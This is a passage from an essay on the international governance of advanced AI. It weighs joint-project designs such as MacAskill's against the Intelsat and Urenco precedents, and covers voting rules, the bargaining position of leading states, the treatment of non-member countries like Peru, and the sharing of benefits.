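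An AI project could copy this by putting complete systems in several member countries. More governments could then seize a model, but the other members would still have theirs. The division of chips would still matter. If the United States has half the computing power and eight partners share the rest equally, each partner has about 6 per cent. In a dispute over voting rules, everyone would know that the United States could continue alone and that a single partner could do little by itself. A fairer voting rule would be unlikely to last unless the members could also leave on roughly equal terms.

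### Why a leader might agree

The obvious objection is that a state with a large lead has no reason to share it. Many of the strategists whom Amadori and colleagues survey expect a small lead to grow into permanent dominance. A government that believes this will see a joint project as giving up that dominance.

Yet the United States shared control of a satellite network that it had the technology and money to build alone, and it committed itself to an international system before consulting its allies. According to Forethought, it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to agree to ground stations and radio frequencies. The Americans expected their technological lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in exchange for control at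 the start.

That exchange is the best evidence that a superior power can give up a voting majority. But Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, while armed forces set up separate satellite systems that its members did not control. A joint AI project that let intelligence agencies keep their own models would similarly make other states less dependent but do little to reduce their exposure to attack.

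A leader that is unsure of staying ahead has a stronger reason to share. Suppose that control of advanced AI is worth 100, that racing for it reduces each of two rivals' payoffs by 10, and that the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 50 to the leader (60 minus 10) and 30 to its rival (40 minus 10), so both would prefer any agreement that gave the leader between 50 and 70 and its rival the rest. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, racing is worth 80 to the leader and nothing to its rival. The leader would then accept no less than 80, leaving its rival at most 20.

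These numbers are invented, but they suggest that rivals should negotiate while the outcome is in doubt. Amadori and colleagues find that even people who want the United States and its allies to win rarely predict victory with confidence and regard China as a serious contender. Leaders might also accept a smaller share than these numbers suggest because they could lose their independence if they lost the race.

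America's allies have more to bargain with than they did in the 1960s, because America needs Dutch and Taiwanese technology to make its chips. MacAskill lists threats to withhold this technology, close markets or even attack data centres. He concedes they are far from likely now, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe AGI is near. Peru cannot make any of these threats and has no chance of winning the race, so it could not get a vote through either kind of bargaining.

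An agreement would also have to hold if the leader succeeded. Intelsat's first agreement required members to renegotiate, and the Americans lost their majority when they did. MacAskill copies this and would settle the permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The delay helped the weaker members of Intelsat because the American lead in satellites was shrinking, but a delay would help the United States if AGI widened its lead. Weaker states should therefore ask to settle the permanent terms before AGI arrives.

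### A club of masters

A joint body can dominate countries that don't belong to it, or members whose votes never change the outcome. It may do so more effectively than a single state, because its members act together and an outsider can no longer play them off against one another. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, another proposal for a joint body, lists the centralisation of power among the challenges it faces.

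MacAskill admits that his small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible option. Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty. To qualify, they could not train large models without permission, or launch cyber attacks or take other "aggressive action" against members. Countries that did not comply would lose all trade related to AI.

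The project would decide whether a country was in good standing, under its two-thirds rule for major decisions. Outsiders could not appeal to an independent judge, and the draft treaty does not define aggressive action. If Peru taxed foreign technology firms, its government would not know whether nine other governments might call the tax aggressive. The two-thirds rule would protect Peru if the project had to vote to exclude a country, but not if each country needed a vote to be included.

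One reply is to let everyone join on fair terms. After 1973 Intelsat had an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside bodies that weighted votes by use or investment. An AI treaty could require a majority of countries as well as a majority of weighted votes for any decision that affects outsiders or small members. Small countries could also elect joint representatives, as Peru does with some of its neighbours at the International Monetary Fund. This would improve Peru's position without making it equal, and Kolodny's doubt about tiny shares would still hold for any single ballot. But if coalitions kept changing, other members would have a reason to seek Peru's support, which a permanent majority would not need.

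Under any voting rule, countries that keep losing votes need a way to appeal outside the joint body, because that body might also abuse its power. Shared control therefore does not replace the right to contest decisions.

### Danger and delay

Sharing control may also spread dangerous technology. Urenco is an example of this risk as well as a model for sharing control. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly two hundred countries could keep its secrets.

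Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban on outside training but only a few take part in the most advanced research. This is sensible for security, but governments without access to that research would have to trust the ones with access. As a compromise, members could vote on whether to release a model's weights without having a copy of them, and a few inspectors chosen by the smaller members could examine the research on their behalf.

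Delay is the other danger. Baruch warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". A board of governors that meets once a month could hardly supervise AI systems that improve every week. It would have to delegate to a manager, who would make most of the important decisions. Intelsat's manager in its early years was COMSAT, an American company that the US government had created for the purpose.

Different decisions could need different numbers of votes, so that pausing work is easier than resuming it. Three of nine founding members might be enough to pause a training run, while restarting it or releasing a model would take six. A pause in training delays the members' work and costs them money, but switching off models that hospitals already use could hurt people at once. Shutting down existing services should therefore need a large majority, except in an emergency that reviewers confirm within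 days. Three members could still pause training to demand favours, which is a reason to make every pause lapse unless a majority extends it.

### Sharing benefits without sharing control

Governments will find it easier to share AI's benefits than to share control of it. The leading state can give away medicines or money without giving up any decisions, as in Aschenbrenner's plan for a victorious United States.

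Under MacAskill's design, half of the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and the other half by population. If about 193 countries qualified, Peru would get roughly 0.05 per cent of the equity. On profits of $1 trillion a year, its share would be about $470 million, or $14 per Peruvian. But the draft treaty promises influence only to members, and only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. As a non-member, Peru would receive its payment only as long as the project considered it to be in good standing.

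A poor country would be foolish to refuse the money, and some benefits do make it less dependent. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their consortium's first products to be scientific breakthroughs, perhaps including new medical treatments, which it could share with other countries at almost no cost. Once Peru, for example, has the formula for a drug and a factory that can make it, nobody can easily take the drug away. But Peru's treasury will come to rely on a yearly dividend, and the threat to stop it will give the project one more way to coerce Peru.
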